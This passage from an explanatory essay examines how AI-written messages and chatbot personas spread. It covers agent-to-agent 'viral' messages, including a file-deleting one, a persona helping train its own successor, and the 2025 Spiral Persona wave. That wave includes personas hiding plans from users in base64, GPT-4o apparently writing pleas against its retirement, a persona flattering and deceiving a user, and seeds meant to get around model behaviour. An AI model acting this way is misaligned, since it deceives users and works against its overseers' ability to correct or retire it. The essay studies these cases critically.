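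Most of the other models tested wrote similarly. Between 47% and 96% of the messages from Kimi, Qwen, GLM, Mistral and Gemini models described agents as nodes, compared with 12% of Llama 3.3's. Llama 3.3's lower rate shows that a model can write such messages without this style, but it doesn't explain why most models use it so often.

The table doesn't rule out that the themes affect spread. If 96% of new messages already mention consciousness or persistence, even a large advantage would barely raise that percentage. Kimi also rewrote messages in every generation, so it could put back a theme as fast as selection removed it.

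Removing the themes tests their effect more directly. On the coding project, versions without them spread less well, especially when the ideology was supremacist. The rewriting itself probably caused some of this loss, since versions rewritten around two of the themes also usually did worse than the originals, though by less. In the chains, removing the themes weakened most ideological messages, but the one about American dominance spread better without them. When Kimi was told to avoid the themes, new searches still found messages that spread well. Action messages showed little consistent difference.

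The researchers also tried steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. They measured how this activity differed between prompts with the themes and plain prompts with the same belief and the same aim of spreading it. They then added this difference to the activity of two models that had an interest to share, such as a love of books. Both models contacted other agents more often. This suggests that models associate the themes with reaching out to others, but the themed prompts may also have urged spreading more strongly, and the steering would then have included that urging.

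Together, these tests suggest that the themes help some messages spread but are common mainly because models tend to write them. A mystical style is therefore weak evidence that selection shaped a message.

### A writer that knew the aim

The main limit of these experiments is that the messages came from a deliberate search, not from undirected copying. Papadopoulos and colleagues told Kimi K2.5 that the aim was to make an idea spread, showed it how earlier messages had scored and asked it for better ones. In the chain experiments, Kimi also read the agents' conversations and looked for weaknesses in the message. The researchers' software kept the best candidates and repeated the process, usually for about nine generations on the coding project and up to 14 in the chains.

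This search used selection as an optimizer. Kimi could read about a message's failure and write a new version to fix it, and the forum has no equivalent. The resulting messages look designed to spread because Kimi designed them to. The results show that such messages are possible and how agents respond to them, but not how often they would appear without a designer. The researchers also note that their search was unlikely to find subtle messages, because Kimi usually wrote explicit instructions to spread.

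Kimi failed to produce a file-deleting message that spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, so the researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which wrote one that did. This was the only message Kimi didn't write, and it contained few of the mystical themes. That fits the production-bias explanation, but it is weak evidence because the themes were less common in action messages anyway.

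### What happens when nobody directs the changes

A longer experiment with the four action messages resembled the forum more closely. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran chains of 20 rounds of 20 meetings each. Between rounds they erased everything except the character file, so a message could persist only there. Nobody proposed improvements to the messages, and any changes came from the agents as they copied them.

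All four messages reached the last round. Two stayed mostly identical to the originals because altered versions soon died out. The cryptocurrency advertisement and the installation script accumulated changes. Some copies listed the agents that had passed them on, and others had softer commands. The researchers tested late versions on new agents in 50 meetings each. For both changed messages, more agents adopted some of the late versions than the original.

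This is some evidence that ordinary copying can improve a message. However, when the true success rate is near 50%, chance typically moves the result of 50 meetings by about seven percentage points, so the best-scoring of several versions will tend to look better than it is. With only 20 meetings in a round, a version can also become common by luck. Testing the winning versions again on a fresh set of agents would help show whether they are better or were just lucky.

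Exact copying keeps a message from fading, but it also prevents improvement. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) similarly points out that an AI model that copies its own file perfectly can multiply but can't evolve, because its copies never differ. The action messages could still change because agents sometimes ignored the instruction to copy them exactly.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, studied selection when neither the agents nor the model rewriting their prompts was told what selection favoured. In each run, 20 agents did arithmetic for 25 rounds. They all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other did not fine mistakes but charged one unit for each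 token, or short piece of text, that an agent wrote.

Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the simulation chose one of the five most profitable survivors, and Claude rewrote that agent's prompt for the replacement agent. Claude's instructions were to vary the prompt and did not mention money. At the start, agents in the second market used about 310 tokens per answer, so a typical agent lost about 210 units a round and would go bankrupt in the fifth round. In a third condition, there was no money, and the simulation replaced two randomly chosen agents each round.

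| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy and length both appeared to rise in the random condition, which had no selection. With ten runs, these increases could be due to chance, but Claude may also tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. Accuracy in the first market ended clearly above the random condition, so Pilgrim and colleagues could attribute the higher accuracy to selection, but they could not attribute the longer answers to it.

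Selection is clear in the second market. Prompts there came to include phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". They read like deliberate attempts to cut costs, although nobody writing them knew that words cost money. Selection favoured short answers, and accuracy collapsed because this model did worse at arithmetic when it wrote less, even though the market never penalised correct answers.

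The simulation also differs from a forum because it ranked agents by profit, using rules the researchers had written. But prompts that looked purposeful evolved even though their writer didn't know what was being selected for. A similar test of messages between agents would have a model rewrite them without knowing that spread mattered, and would include a condition in which the messages that continued were selected at random.

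### A persona that helped train its successor

A 2026 experiment on persona self-replication tested whether a persona could help produce a copy of itself through training, given the means to do so. The researchers took the persona from Reddit, where users had shared a prompt that made chatbots describe themselves as awakened and always becoming something new. They first made GPT-4o receptive to the persona by fine-tuning it (training it further) on 224 conversations they had designed, many with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the user.

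In the next stage, Claude explained fine-tuning to the persona and asked what a successor should keep. Claude turned the answers into a specification that listed types of user, topics, behaviours, vocabulary and things to avoid. It then wrote the users' side of 50 new conversations, and the persona wrote the replies. The researchers fine-tuned an ordinary copy of GPT-4o only on these conversations.

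To measure the result, they showed each model seven descriptions of what it might be, including the awakened persona, told it that its identity might be switched to any of them, and had it rate each one from −2 to +2. A model's score was its rating for the persona minus its average rating for the other six. Without the persona's prompt, ordinary GPT-4o scored −1.08, the model from the first stage scored +0.88 and the successor scored +1.38. Fine-tuning on the same 50 conversations had much less effect on Llama 3.3 70B, raising its score from +0.25 to +0.42.

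The successor's higher score doesn't show that the persona chose better training material than the researchers did. The two sets of conversations differed in size, content and purpose, and each model had only four trials. A fairer comparison would use another 50 conversations in which the same persona writes the replies but someone else writes the specification.

The researchers also tested whether the persona could recognise its own answers. For each of 50 questions, it saw its own answer and another model's, and had to pick its own. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

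| Model compared with the original persona | Original correctly picked itself |
|---|---|
| An identical copy with the persona's prompt | 52% |
| The successor with the prompt | 58% |
| The successor without the prompt | 98% |
| Fine-tuned Llama with the prompt | 52% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o with the prompt | 22% |

With the persona's prompt, the successor was hard to tell from the original. This doesn't show that they were identical, because a result of 58% on 50 questions is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 71%. Training had made the successor prefer the persona, but when it answered without the prompt, the original could almost always tell the two apart.

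The 22% result shows that the original could tell its answers from those of ordinary GPT-4o with the prompt, but usually picked the wrong ones as its own. This makes scores near 50% hard to interpret. They could mean that two models are alike, or that the judge notices differences and misreads them about half the time. Scores also depended on the judge's instructions. In an earlier version, the judge chose the fine-tuned Llama's answers over its own 74% of the time, and the researchers then added a warning about exaggerated imitations. Llama's later score of 52% is therefore weak evidence of a faithful copy.

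Hintze lists copying a model and fine-tuning the copy as one way models could reproduce, but did not test it. When a new model was instead trained on samples of a small model's writing, it learned only part of what the small model knew. The persona's successor avoided most of that problem because it began as GPT-4o, which already had the knowledge and skills, so the 50 conversations only had to change its character.

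The researchers chose the persona, made a model receptive to it, decided that it should have a successor and ran the training. Claude supplied the technical explanation, the structure of the specification and half of each conversation. The persona contributed its preferences and replies. It had no competing copies, so there was no selection.

The experiment shows that a persona can help guide its own copying when people and another model do most of the work. It doesn't show that the persona has a goal of being copied, since a model playing any character could have answered the question about what a successor should keep. By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, a persona with that goal would change its answers if it learned that those answers would make training fail.

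## Chain letters, viral posts and word frequencies

People copied letters, posts and phrases long before language models existed, and some of that copying left records. These records are useful because a paper letter has no aims of its own. If it looks as if it is trying to spread, the explanation must lie in the people who wrote and copied it.

### The St Jude letter

Oliver Goodenough received a chain letter in Vermont in March 1994. *Nature* published it that September with a commentary by Goodenough and Dawkins (1994), *The 'St Jude' mind virus*.

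The Paper Chain Letter Archive's *With Love All Things are Possible* (1994) reproduces a chain letter that promises good luck within four days to anyone who sends it on. The letter asks for 20 copies and says it must leave the reader's hands within 96 hours. It then gives examples. One man had copies made and won 20 million dollars in a lottery. Another threw the letter away and died nine days later. A woman in California put off retyping her faded copy and had expensive car problems, but got a new car once she typed it.

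The letter reads like the work of a skilled manipulator, but it contains mistakes that no manipulator would want. The story about the car seems particularly clever, because photocopies of photocopies fade and the letter can survive only if someone retypes it. One of the mistakes is in a sentence that reads "This is true even if you are not superstitious" in a 1979 version reproduced in *Chain Letter Evolution* (VanArsdale, 1998). In Goodenough's copy, "true" has become "love".

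### A family tree of letters

Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, worked out how 33 chain letters from 1980 to 1995 were related. The letters had 15 different titles and 25 different names for their supposed original author. The researchers compared each pair of letters using a program that compresses files by removing repetition. If each letter takes up 1,000 units when compressed alone, two unrelated letters compressed together would take up about 2,000 units, and two identical ones about 1,000. A pair that takes up 1,600 units together has a relatedness of 25%, because the separate total of 2,000 is 25% larger than 1,600. The researchers then used software to build a family tree from the scores for all the pairs.

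Letters that shared an unusual feature were almost always on the same branch. All the letters that mentioned St Jude were together, for example, and so were those in which an officer's winnings had grown from $70,000 to $470,000. One letter combined features from two branches, apparently because someone had both versions to hand while typing.

The tree is good evidence of inheritance, but weaker evidence of selection. Bennett and colleagues found that the parts needed for copying never changed, while unfamiliar names changed constantly. "Dadditt", for example, also appeared as "Craduit" and "Brandt". Readers may have thrown away letters with garbled instructions, which would be selection. But a typist can work out a smudged word in an instruction from the rest of the sentence, which doesn't help with a strange surname. The instructions would then survive through production bias, even if every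 version was copied equally often.

The same doubt applies to a pair of linked changes. In older letters, General Welch lost his life but received money "before his death". In later ones, Gene Welch lost his wife and received the money "before her death". Bennett and colleagues compare these changes to two mutations that would each be harmful alone, but one attentive typist could have made both at once.

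### How one postscript took over

To show selection, researchers need evidence that some versions left more copies than others. VanArsdale, a mathematician, collected more than 900 dated chain letters and counted how many had each feature in each period. One postscript reads "Do not send money. Please do not ignore this. It works." In the main family of luck letters, it appears on none of the 31 letters dated between 1959 and 1977, three of the seven from 1978 and 1979, and all 160 from 1980 to 2005, including several where copyists had evidently cut part of it. Other shared details suggest that the letters with the postscript all descend from a single one.

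The postscript could have spread even if it led only a few more people to copy the letter. VanArsdale imagines a stable population in which five of every 100 recipients send out 20 copies each. If one more recipient in every 100 sends out copies of a new version, 100 letters lead to 120. This is the same advantage of 1.2 as in the worked example of the Price equation. With a new generation every week, the number of copies doubles in about 27 days, and 20 copies become 26 million in 18 months.

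That calculation leaves out luck, which matters a great deal at the start. If each recipient independently has a 6% chance of sending 20 copies, a version with this advantage that starts with 20 copies will still die out about two times in three. VanArsdale estimates that Americans received more than 2.2 billion luck letters between 1970 and 2000, so the archive is a tiny sample in which failed versions rarely appear.

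The counts also don't show which words helped the letters spread. The earliest known letter with the full postscript also added a condition, that the reader would get good luck only "provided you in turn send it back out". VanArsdale can't tell which of the two mattered more. Versions on the internet soon lost the postscript but kept the condition and still spread, which is some evidence that the condition mattered.

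The story about the car probably did help. It appears in none of the 15 letters from 1984 to 1986 titled "With love all things are possible", but in 24 of the 25 letters from 1990 to 1992 with only that title. Many letters with the story also say that Welch's wife died after 51 days, where older ones say six. Someone probably misread a faded "six" as "51", and the mistake spread with the story. VanArsdale calls such features riders. In Sober's terms, there was selection of "51 days" but probably not for it.

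People deliberately wrote most of the changes that succeeded, though VanArsdale thinks they often didn't foresee why the changes would work. Others were accidents, such as when a demand for five copies within 24 hours became a demand for 24 copies. Human authorship can explain where the postscript came from, but not why it is on all 160 later letters, since nobody controlled what millions of people copied.

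### Copying and pasting on Facebook

Facebook later provided a much more complete record. Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014), in *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, studied 4,087 families of posts that people had copied more than 460 million times in total, mostly between 2009 and 2011. Facebook had no share button at the time, so people pasted or retyped a friend's post and sometimes changed it. The researchers linked each new version to the most similar one that the user's friends had already posted. This gave an estimate of who copied whom, information that Nettle considers necessary for identifying selection in culture.

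One post began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked readers who agreed to post it for the rest of the day. People copied that exact wording more than 470,000 times. Across all versions of the post, 11% of copies contained a new change, a share that Adamic and colleagues call the mutation rate.

They also looked for four-word phrases associated with more copying by comparing versions of a post that contained each phrase with versions of the same post that did not.

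| Phrase | Average number of copies, relative to versions without the phrase | Families of posts |
|---|---|---|
| see how many people | 2.85 times | 25 |
| paste if you agree | 2.84 times | 25 |
| please post this as | 2.59 times | 23 |
| if you love your | 2.00 times | 21 |
| proud to be a | 1.79 times | 20 |

Some of these closely resemble the imaginary forum's "pass this on". Another common form claimed that most readers won't copy the post but that the few with some good quality will. Versions with such wording averaged 10.98 copies, compared with 7.05 for all versions. In 102 of the 144 families where this wording appeared, the person who introduced it had already used it in another post or had a friend who had, so people were probably carrying it from one post to another.

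These are correlations, and they may exaggerate how much the phrases helped. A version that appears early has more time to collect copies, so any phrase it contains will look successful. The table also shows the phrases with the highest ratios out of a large number, and some of these will be high by luck. However, the researchers also picked out the four most widespread phrases, regardless of their ratios, and all four had ratios above 1.4, including "copy and paste this" and "this as your status".

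Versions that had accidentally picked up text from Facebook's buttons were only a quarter as popular as those without it. Readers may have been less willing to copy a post that looked broken, which would be selection against the error. They may also have copied the post and removed the stray words, which would not be.

The health care post also seemed to adapt to new audiences, because people wrote parodies and rebuttals and each version spread among those who liked it. On a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), people who posted the original averaged −0.87. Those who posted a version saying that nobody should be without a beer because they can't afford one averaged 0.22, and those who posted one attacking "Obamacare" averaged 0.96. If we saw only the totals, we might think that the post had searched for ways to reach conservatives.

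Identical posts were not always copies of each other. One game asked people to paste the text and add their place of birth, so many people born in the same large city independently produced the same version. A researcher who counted every match as a copy would have overestimated how well these versions spread.

*The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) points out that copying and pasting makes little sense on networks with a "Share" button. The button copies a post exactly, so it removes most of the variation in wording that Adamic and colleagues studied.

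### Why people share some things and not others

If most of the articles people share are angry, the reason may be that most articles are angry. Berger and Milkman (2011), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, could rule this out because they also had a record of what people did not share. They collected all 6,956 articles that appeared on the New York Times home page over three months in 2008 and recorded which ones reached the newspaper's most e-mailed list, as about 20% did. Raters scored 2,566 of the articles for the emotions they evoked, and a program counted positive and negative words in all 6,956.

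Positive articles were more likely to make the list than negative ones, but the particular emotion mattered too. An article one standard deviation angrier than average had a 34% higher estimated chance of making the list. The increase was 30% for awe and 21% for anxiety, while sadness lowered the chance by 16%. Berger and Milkman think people share more when an emotion agitates or excites them. Disgust made no clear difference, unlike in Heath and colleagues' study of urban legends, perhaps because few New York Times articles are disgusting.

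Berger and Milkman controlled for where each article appeared on the home page, how long it was and how famous its author was, among other things. An angry article may still differ from a calm one in ways they didn't measure, so they also ran experiments in which they varied the emotion themselves. In one, 45 people read about an airline that had damaged a band's guitars. Those who read that the airline refused to pay rated their willingness to share the story at 5.71 out of 7, compared with 3.37 for those who read a milder version. In another, 49 people read about a sausage company's new spokesman and were more willing to share the story if he was a rabbi (3.97) than if he was a farmer (2.92). These experiments are better evidence than the article data that emotion causes sharing, but they were small and measured only what people said they would do.

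Correlations have been more problematic in research on moral language. *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks* (Brady et al., 2017) analysed more than 560,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "hate", was associated with about 20% more retweets. *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (Burton, Cruz and Hahn, 2021) applied the same method to other sets of tweets and found that the association was inconsistent. It also showed that the method could produce an equally convincing result for an absurd measure, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z occurred in a tweet.

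Brady and Van Bavel responded with a replication, whose analysis they had planned in advance, and a pooled analysis of many datasets. They still found an association, but a smaller one of around 13% per word. These results make it less likely that the original finding was a fluke, but they don't show that the words caused the retweets, because people who use moral and emotional language may also have more enthusiastic followers.

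Random assignment deals with that problem. The website Upworthy used to write several headlines for each story and show each one to a random group of visitors. In *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (2023), Robertson and colleagues analysed about 105,000 of these headlines, which visitors had seen some 370 million times. For a headline of average length, each additional negative word increased the share of visitors who clicked by 2.3%. Each comparison was between headlines for the same story, shown to similar groups of visitors, so differences between audiences can't explain the result. But Upworthy's staff wrote whole headlines rather than changing one word at a time, so the negative headlines may have differed in other ways. Clicks also don't measure how often people passed a story on, which is what contributes to fitness.

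Upworthy's editors tested several headlines and kept the one that got the most clicks, so a reader who thought the site's headlines were optimized for clicks would have been right. Headlines from a site that never ran such tests could come to look similar if people reposted the most clickable ones.

### Popularity without differences in quality

Researchers use null models to test the intuition that a very popular post is popular because of something special about it. These models leave out any such difference between posts and show what would happen without it.

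Adamic and colleagues used a null model called the Yule process, in which every existing copy of a post is equally likely to be copied next and a fixed fraction of copies contain a change that starts a new version. If changes are rare, the fraction of versions that end up with at least y copies is about 1/y, so half of all versions have a single copy, one in 100 has at least 100, and one in 10,000 has at least 10,000. In the model, no version is better than another, and some get more copies because they are older or luckier. The more copies a version has, the more likely it is to be copied again.

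On Facebook, the popularity of versions followed a curve of the predicted kind in 121 of the 123 largest families of posts, and its steepness was very close to the predicted value. Adamic and colleagues conclude that most changes didn't affect copying, though some phrases increased it. They acknowledge that many other processes can produce similar curves, so a good fit shows that differences in appeal aren't needed to explain the unequal popularity, but it doesn't rule them out.

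Weng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Twitter in *Competition Among Memes in a World with Limited Attention* (2012). Their simulated users either posted something new or reposted something they had recently seen, and could no longer see older posts. Although all posts were equally appealing, a few became enormously popular while most disappeared quickly, much as hashtags did on the real Twitter. Popularity was much less unequal when the researchers connected the users at random, so the result depended on the network as well as on limited attention.

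The Music Lab experiment showed that luck produces such inequality in practice, which simulations can show only to be possible. Salganik, Dodds and Watts reported it in 2006 in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight separate "worlds". Visitors in each world could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

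The choices of visitors who couldn't see downloads were used to measure each song's appeal. In the other worlds, where visitors could see downloads, the gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider, and different songs succeeded in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. One song that ranked 26th for appeal came first in one world and 40th in another.

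If we had seen only the world where that song came first, we would probably have found reasons for its success in the music. Similarly, when an AI output spreads, we normally see one history and can't rerun it, so a single success is poor evidence that its wording helped it spread. Evidence from many patterns, or from the same pattern in several separate communities, is much better.

### Testing word counts for selection

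Records of language change go back centuries, but they usually show only how often people used each form and not who learned it from whom. *Detecting Evolutionary Forces in Language Change*, published by Newberry and colleagues in 2017, borrows a test from genetics that needs only these frequencies. Suppose a form's share of uses is x₁ at time t₁ and x₂ at time t₂. The test scales the change as follows:

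Y = (x₂ − x₁)/√(2x₁(1 − x₁)(t₂ − t₁))

The scaling is needed because drift causes larger swings when a form's share is near 50% than when it is near zero or 100%. Over the same length of time, a rise from 10% to 13% gives the same scaled change, Y, as a rise from 50% to 55%. Under drift alone, the values of Y for successive periods should average about zero. If they are consistently positive or negative, a standard statistical test rejects drift.

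Newberry and colleagues applied this test to 36 American English verbs that have had both a regular and an irregular past tense. They could reject drift for only six. Two had moved towards the regular form, such as "smelled", and four towards the irregular form, such as "snuck" and "dove". For the other 30, chance could account for the changes, although the test may have had too little data to detect a weak advantage. Drift was stronger in rarer words, as the theory predicts for smaller populations.

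*Challenges in Detecting Evolutionary Forces in Language Change Using Diachronic Corpora* (Karjus and colleagues, 2020) shows that the results of the test for selection depend on how the researcher groups the texts into periods. Short periods contain few examples of each verb, so the shares of its forms are noisy, while long periods leave few changes to test. When Karjus and colleagues grouped the same data differently, the result changed for some verbs. They also simulated changes with a known strength of selection and found that the test could miss very strong selection, because the new form took over within a few periods. They consider the approach promising, but a result that appears with only one way of grouping the data deserves little confidence.

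Even if the test correctly rejects drift, it shows only a consistent push in one direction, which biased copying can produce without any selection. Newberry and colleagues suggest that "dove" benefited from rhyming with "drove", which became more common as people began to drive cars. If so, speakers may have had a production bias, forming "dove" by analogy even when the people around them said "dived".

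### "Delve" and other chatbot favourites

Early versions of ChatGPT used the word "delve" unusually often. People then began to use it more, and later its use fell in some settings. Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, proposes a sequence that could explain this. A model favours an ordinary word, so people see it more often and some start using it. Once the word is common enough that people recognise it as typical of AI, it may sound generic or inauthentic, and they start to avoid it.

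The evidence is strongest for the uptake. Written text is hard to interpret because a chatbot may have written some of it. *Technohybridism* cites an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. A rise in the use of "delve" in those abstracts could therefore come entirely from the models' production bias, even if no scientist learned the word from a chatbot.

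Speech avoids much of this problem. Han describes a study of spontaneous speech by Yakura and colleagues, in which the words ChatGPT favoured most strongly increased most in use after its release. In a randomized experiment by the same researchers, people who had a brief conversation with an AI that used a particular word were more likely to use that word themselves afterwards. The speech records suggest that people are picking up words from chatbots on a large scale.

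Whether people avoid words that sound like AI is much less certain. Yakura and colleagues found that the use of "delve" fell in several kinds of podcast, but later versions of the model also used the word much less. People may have used it less because it sounded like AI, or just because they encountered it less often. Geng and Trotta found that several well-known ChatGPT words became less common in academic writing after early 2024. Scientists may have stopped using these words themselves, or they may have been deleting them from chatbot-written text.

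Han proposes comparing words that models favour equally but that differ in how widely people associate them with AI. If people avoid words that sound like AI, the widely recognised ones should level off or decline while the others keep spreading. Model updates provide another comparison. If exposure drives people's word use, a change in how often the model uses a word should be followed, after a delay, by a change in how often people use it, and the effect should be largest among those who use the model most.

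## Chatbot personas that users passed on, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, chatbot users began passing on whole personas as well as words. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gave the first detailed account. It describes chatbot personas that claimed to be self-aware, talked constantly about spirals and recursion, and got their users to help create more personas like them. Lopez, an AI researcher, called them Spiral Personas. This case resembles the imaginary forum more closely than any laboratory experiment does, because ordinary people did the posting and nobody had set out to study them.

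### A search by hand

Lopez read through "hundreds if not thousands" of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and used no AI to find or record cases, in case an AI sabotaged the work. Many accounts followed a similar course. In April 2025, a user with a new interest in ChatGPT would report that their AI had "awakened", then post an introduction with a long manifesto by the persona. Posts about the AI gradually replaced posts about the user's earlier interests, and the AI wrote more and more of the posts. Some of these user-AI pairs, which called themselves dyads, started a project such as a subreddit, a website or a campaign for AI rights. By July, some users did little but paste their AI's text, and two personas could hold a long conversation through them.

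These are the cases that Lopez noticed, not a sample of chatbot users. They leave out anyone who had the same kind of conversation and told nobody. People with projects post more and are easier to find, so the search probably exaggerated how common projects were. *Parasitic AI*, Lopez's March 2026 follow-up for CivAI, puts the share with projects at about 30%. Lopez also found few transcripts, so usually couldn't see what the user had typed first. The 2025 post names heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but doesn't compare these users with other people on the same forums.

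### A sudden start

Lopez found almost no cases like this before January 2025, although GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model behind most of them, had been available since May 2024. A few appeared early in the year, and the number rose sharply at the start of April. Lopez suspects that OpenAI's 27 March update to GPT-4o started the rise, because two other changes came after it had begun. On 10 April OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory of past chats, which some users thought had helped their persona emerge, and in late April it released a version of GPT-4o that became notorious for flattery. The memory feature could have started the rise only if OpenAI had already been testing it on a lot of people.

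If that update made GPT-4o slightly more likely to speak as such a persona, many unconnected users would have encountered one within days. Copying can also produce scattered cases followed by a steep rise, but it doesn't explain why the rise came just after an update. But the timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because with three changes in about a month, almost any starting date that spring would have been close to one of them.

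The number of conversations matters too. Lopez estimates that GPT-4o took part in about 15.8 billion chats between 1 April and 7 August 2025, assuming that 190 million daily users each started one chat a day and that GPT-4o handled 65% of those chats. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reports that Lopez put the number of cases at roughly 10,000 at one point in 2025, on five platforms including Reddit and Discord. On these figures, if one chat in 1.6 million had led to a case, the model could have produced all of them without any copying.

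Both numbers are rough. *Spiralism* (Jacobs, 2026) describes the 10,000 as accounts rather than cases, and one person can have several accounts. Counting people who never posted about their persona would raise the rate. Even so, something a model very rarely does can look like a movement when this many people use the model.

### Seeds, spores and symbols

Users certainly did some copying, since they shared prompts they called seeds. Lopez tried a few of them on ChatGPT 5, which people in these communities complained was less "emergent". About half the time, a persona with "the right sort of vibe" appeared, so a short text could carry the general character into a new conversation with a different model. But the trial was informal. Lopez doesn't say how many attempts there were, judged the results alone, and reports no comparison with ordinary questions about AI consciousness. Without that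 comparison, we can't tell whether the wording of the seeds made a difference.

Most seeds described the kind of persona to summon and included wording to get around the model's usual behaviour, often in imitation computer code. A "spore" was a larger collection of information that defined one persona, so that it could reappear in a new chat or on another company's model. Most people made spores for their own use, although some posted them widely. A seed that works adds a new case by giving a persona to someone who didn't have one, whereas a spore usually keeps an existing persona going for the same user.

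It isn't clear how many cases began with a seed. In the few transcripts that Lopez had found by September 2025, users had often started with one. By March 2026, Lopez thought the behaviour had usually arisen spontaneously. Both could be true, since people who know about seeds may be more likely to publish their transcripts. If the later judgement is right, most cases were not copied from an earlier one through a seed.

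Some of what the personas exchanged was probably too vague to copy well. Many signed their messages with strings of emojis and alchemical symbols, which Lopez thinks may have served as miniature spores. Lopez gave one such message to several models and told them only that it was meant for an AI. ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 3.5 all interpreted it as something about connection and breaking free. Kimi K2 interpreted it as advice on protecting human imagination, and Claude Sonnet 4 answered that it had no meaning. Lopez concluded that the symbols conveyed some meaning, but rather inaccurately. A persona that relied on them to spread would lose most of its details after a few copies.

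There are also signs of deliberate effort. Lopez decoded a conversation between two personas in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their users probably couldn't read it. One message, quoted in the CivAI article, set a schedule of three posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two Medium posts a week. New recruits were to paste a seed into several AI systems and report back. Anyone who did this and kept the seeds that worked best would be optimizing them. But Lopez doesn't report that anyone followed the schedule, and a model playing a character in a secret movement is quite likely to write such a plan.

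### Who read the posts?

If the personas spread mainly through posts about them, those posts needed readers. Drawing on a report in The Verge, Brinsa (2026) writes in *A Religion With No Church* that many of the accounts got little or no engagement. In the 2025 discussion under Lopez's post, people had already described subreddits with about ten subscribers, where hardly anyone but the creator posted and no post had more than one upvote. Users there seemed absorbed in their own AI and rarely wrote about anyone else's. One post in The Verge's report, as AInauten (2026) summarises it, ended by urging people to spread the knowledge through books, scientific papers, social media, videos and music, which could only work if people saw the post.

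This counts against sharing as the main cause, but not conclusively. Fitness is an average, and in the Facebook records a few versions of a post got most of the copies while many got only one. A single popular seed could have started hundreds of cases even if thousands of manifestos went unread. People can also copy a seed without upvoting it. Lopez's figures don't include the share of new users who had seen someone else's persona before their own appeared, which would be the useful number here.

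Posts that no person read could still end up in the training data of later models. Lopez found that many manifestos were written explicitly to get into that data, and Brinsa suggests that some adherents aimed their message more at future datasets than at people.

### How the wave ended

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, and Lopez noticed a marked drop in persona activity that month. Some users had already stopped by then, often after catching their persona in a blatant lie. Others protested at the loss of GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it within days. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking for its return. Lopez came to doubt that the model had gained such defenders by luck alone. But people who had lost a companion had their own reasons to complain, and those who already let the chatbot write their posts would probably let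 it write their complaints.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o for a second time, on 13 February, and this retirement lasted. At the time, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day, or perhaps 100,000 people by the estimate in Fortune (2026). Spiralist posts then dropped sharply, according to TechRepublic, which cites The Verge. In March, Lopez wrote that about half of the tracked accounts had stopped posting about spirals since the previous August. In the August 2026 coverage, Lopez said about half of the accounts originally recorded were still active and devoted to the subject. These figures don't show how much of the decline followed each retirement.

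Besides retiring the model, OpenAI had trained its models not to support awakened personas and had redirected suspicious conversations to a different model, according to the paper on the 2026 persona self-replication experiment. The seeds stayed online throughout, and some users still badly wanted their personas back. Spread therefore depended on how readily the model would adopt the persona, as well as on the wording of the seeds and the enthusiasm of the users. This fits production bias, but it also fits spread by copying, which would stop when models no longer took up the persona, just as an infection dies out when new hosts become immune.

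Some users moved their personas to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok or Claude. Lopez considers these moves successful on most major models, while the self-replication researchers say the moves generally failed to reproduce the persona faithfully. They may be using different standards, since a new model can talk about spirals and awakening without sounding like the character a user had spent months with.

### What was spreading?

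Lopez thinks of the persona as the agent and the model as the substrate it runs on. One reason is that the same persona can continue on another company's model. Another is that personas seemed to regard the end of a chat as something like death, and often used the word "ache" for their lack of continuity between chats. As far as Lopez knows, this is neither a human experience nor a common idea in science fiction.

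Neither reason is strong evidence of a goal. Two models given the same description of a character will write similar things whether or not anything is trying to survive the move. The later CivAI article explains the ache more simply, saying that the AI seems to be predicting what a human in its situation would feel. Lopez doesn't claim that most personas were scheming. After considering them as friends, parasites and would-be conquerors, Lopez judged it most likely that the harm to users had mostly emerged without malice on the persona's part.

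The personas' own statements don't help much. One user spent six months believing that a ChatGPT persona might be conscious, until Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged the persona's claims. ChatGPT then told the user, "We thought that's what you wanted." Lopez suspects this confession was also an attempt to please the user.

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas treats the persona as a symptom of a spreading text pattern. He compares the pattern to a virus or, better, a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold too. Prions can appear spontaneously and then spread, much as GPT-4o sometimes produced a persona unprompted and users then passed it on. On this view, personas that appear to suffer could become common because people help those who seem to be suffering. One reader objected that training, not Darwinian selection, shapes these personas. That is a fair point about the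 models, but the seeds that users pass on can still vary, and people can copy some more than others.

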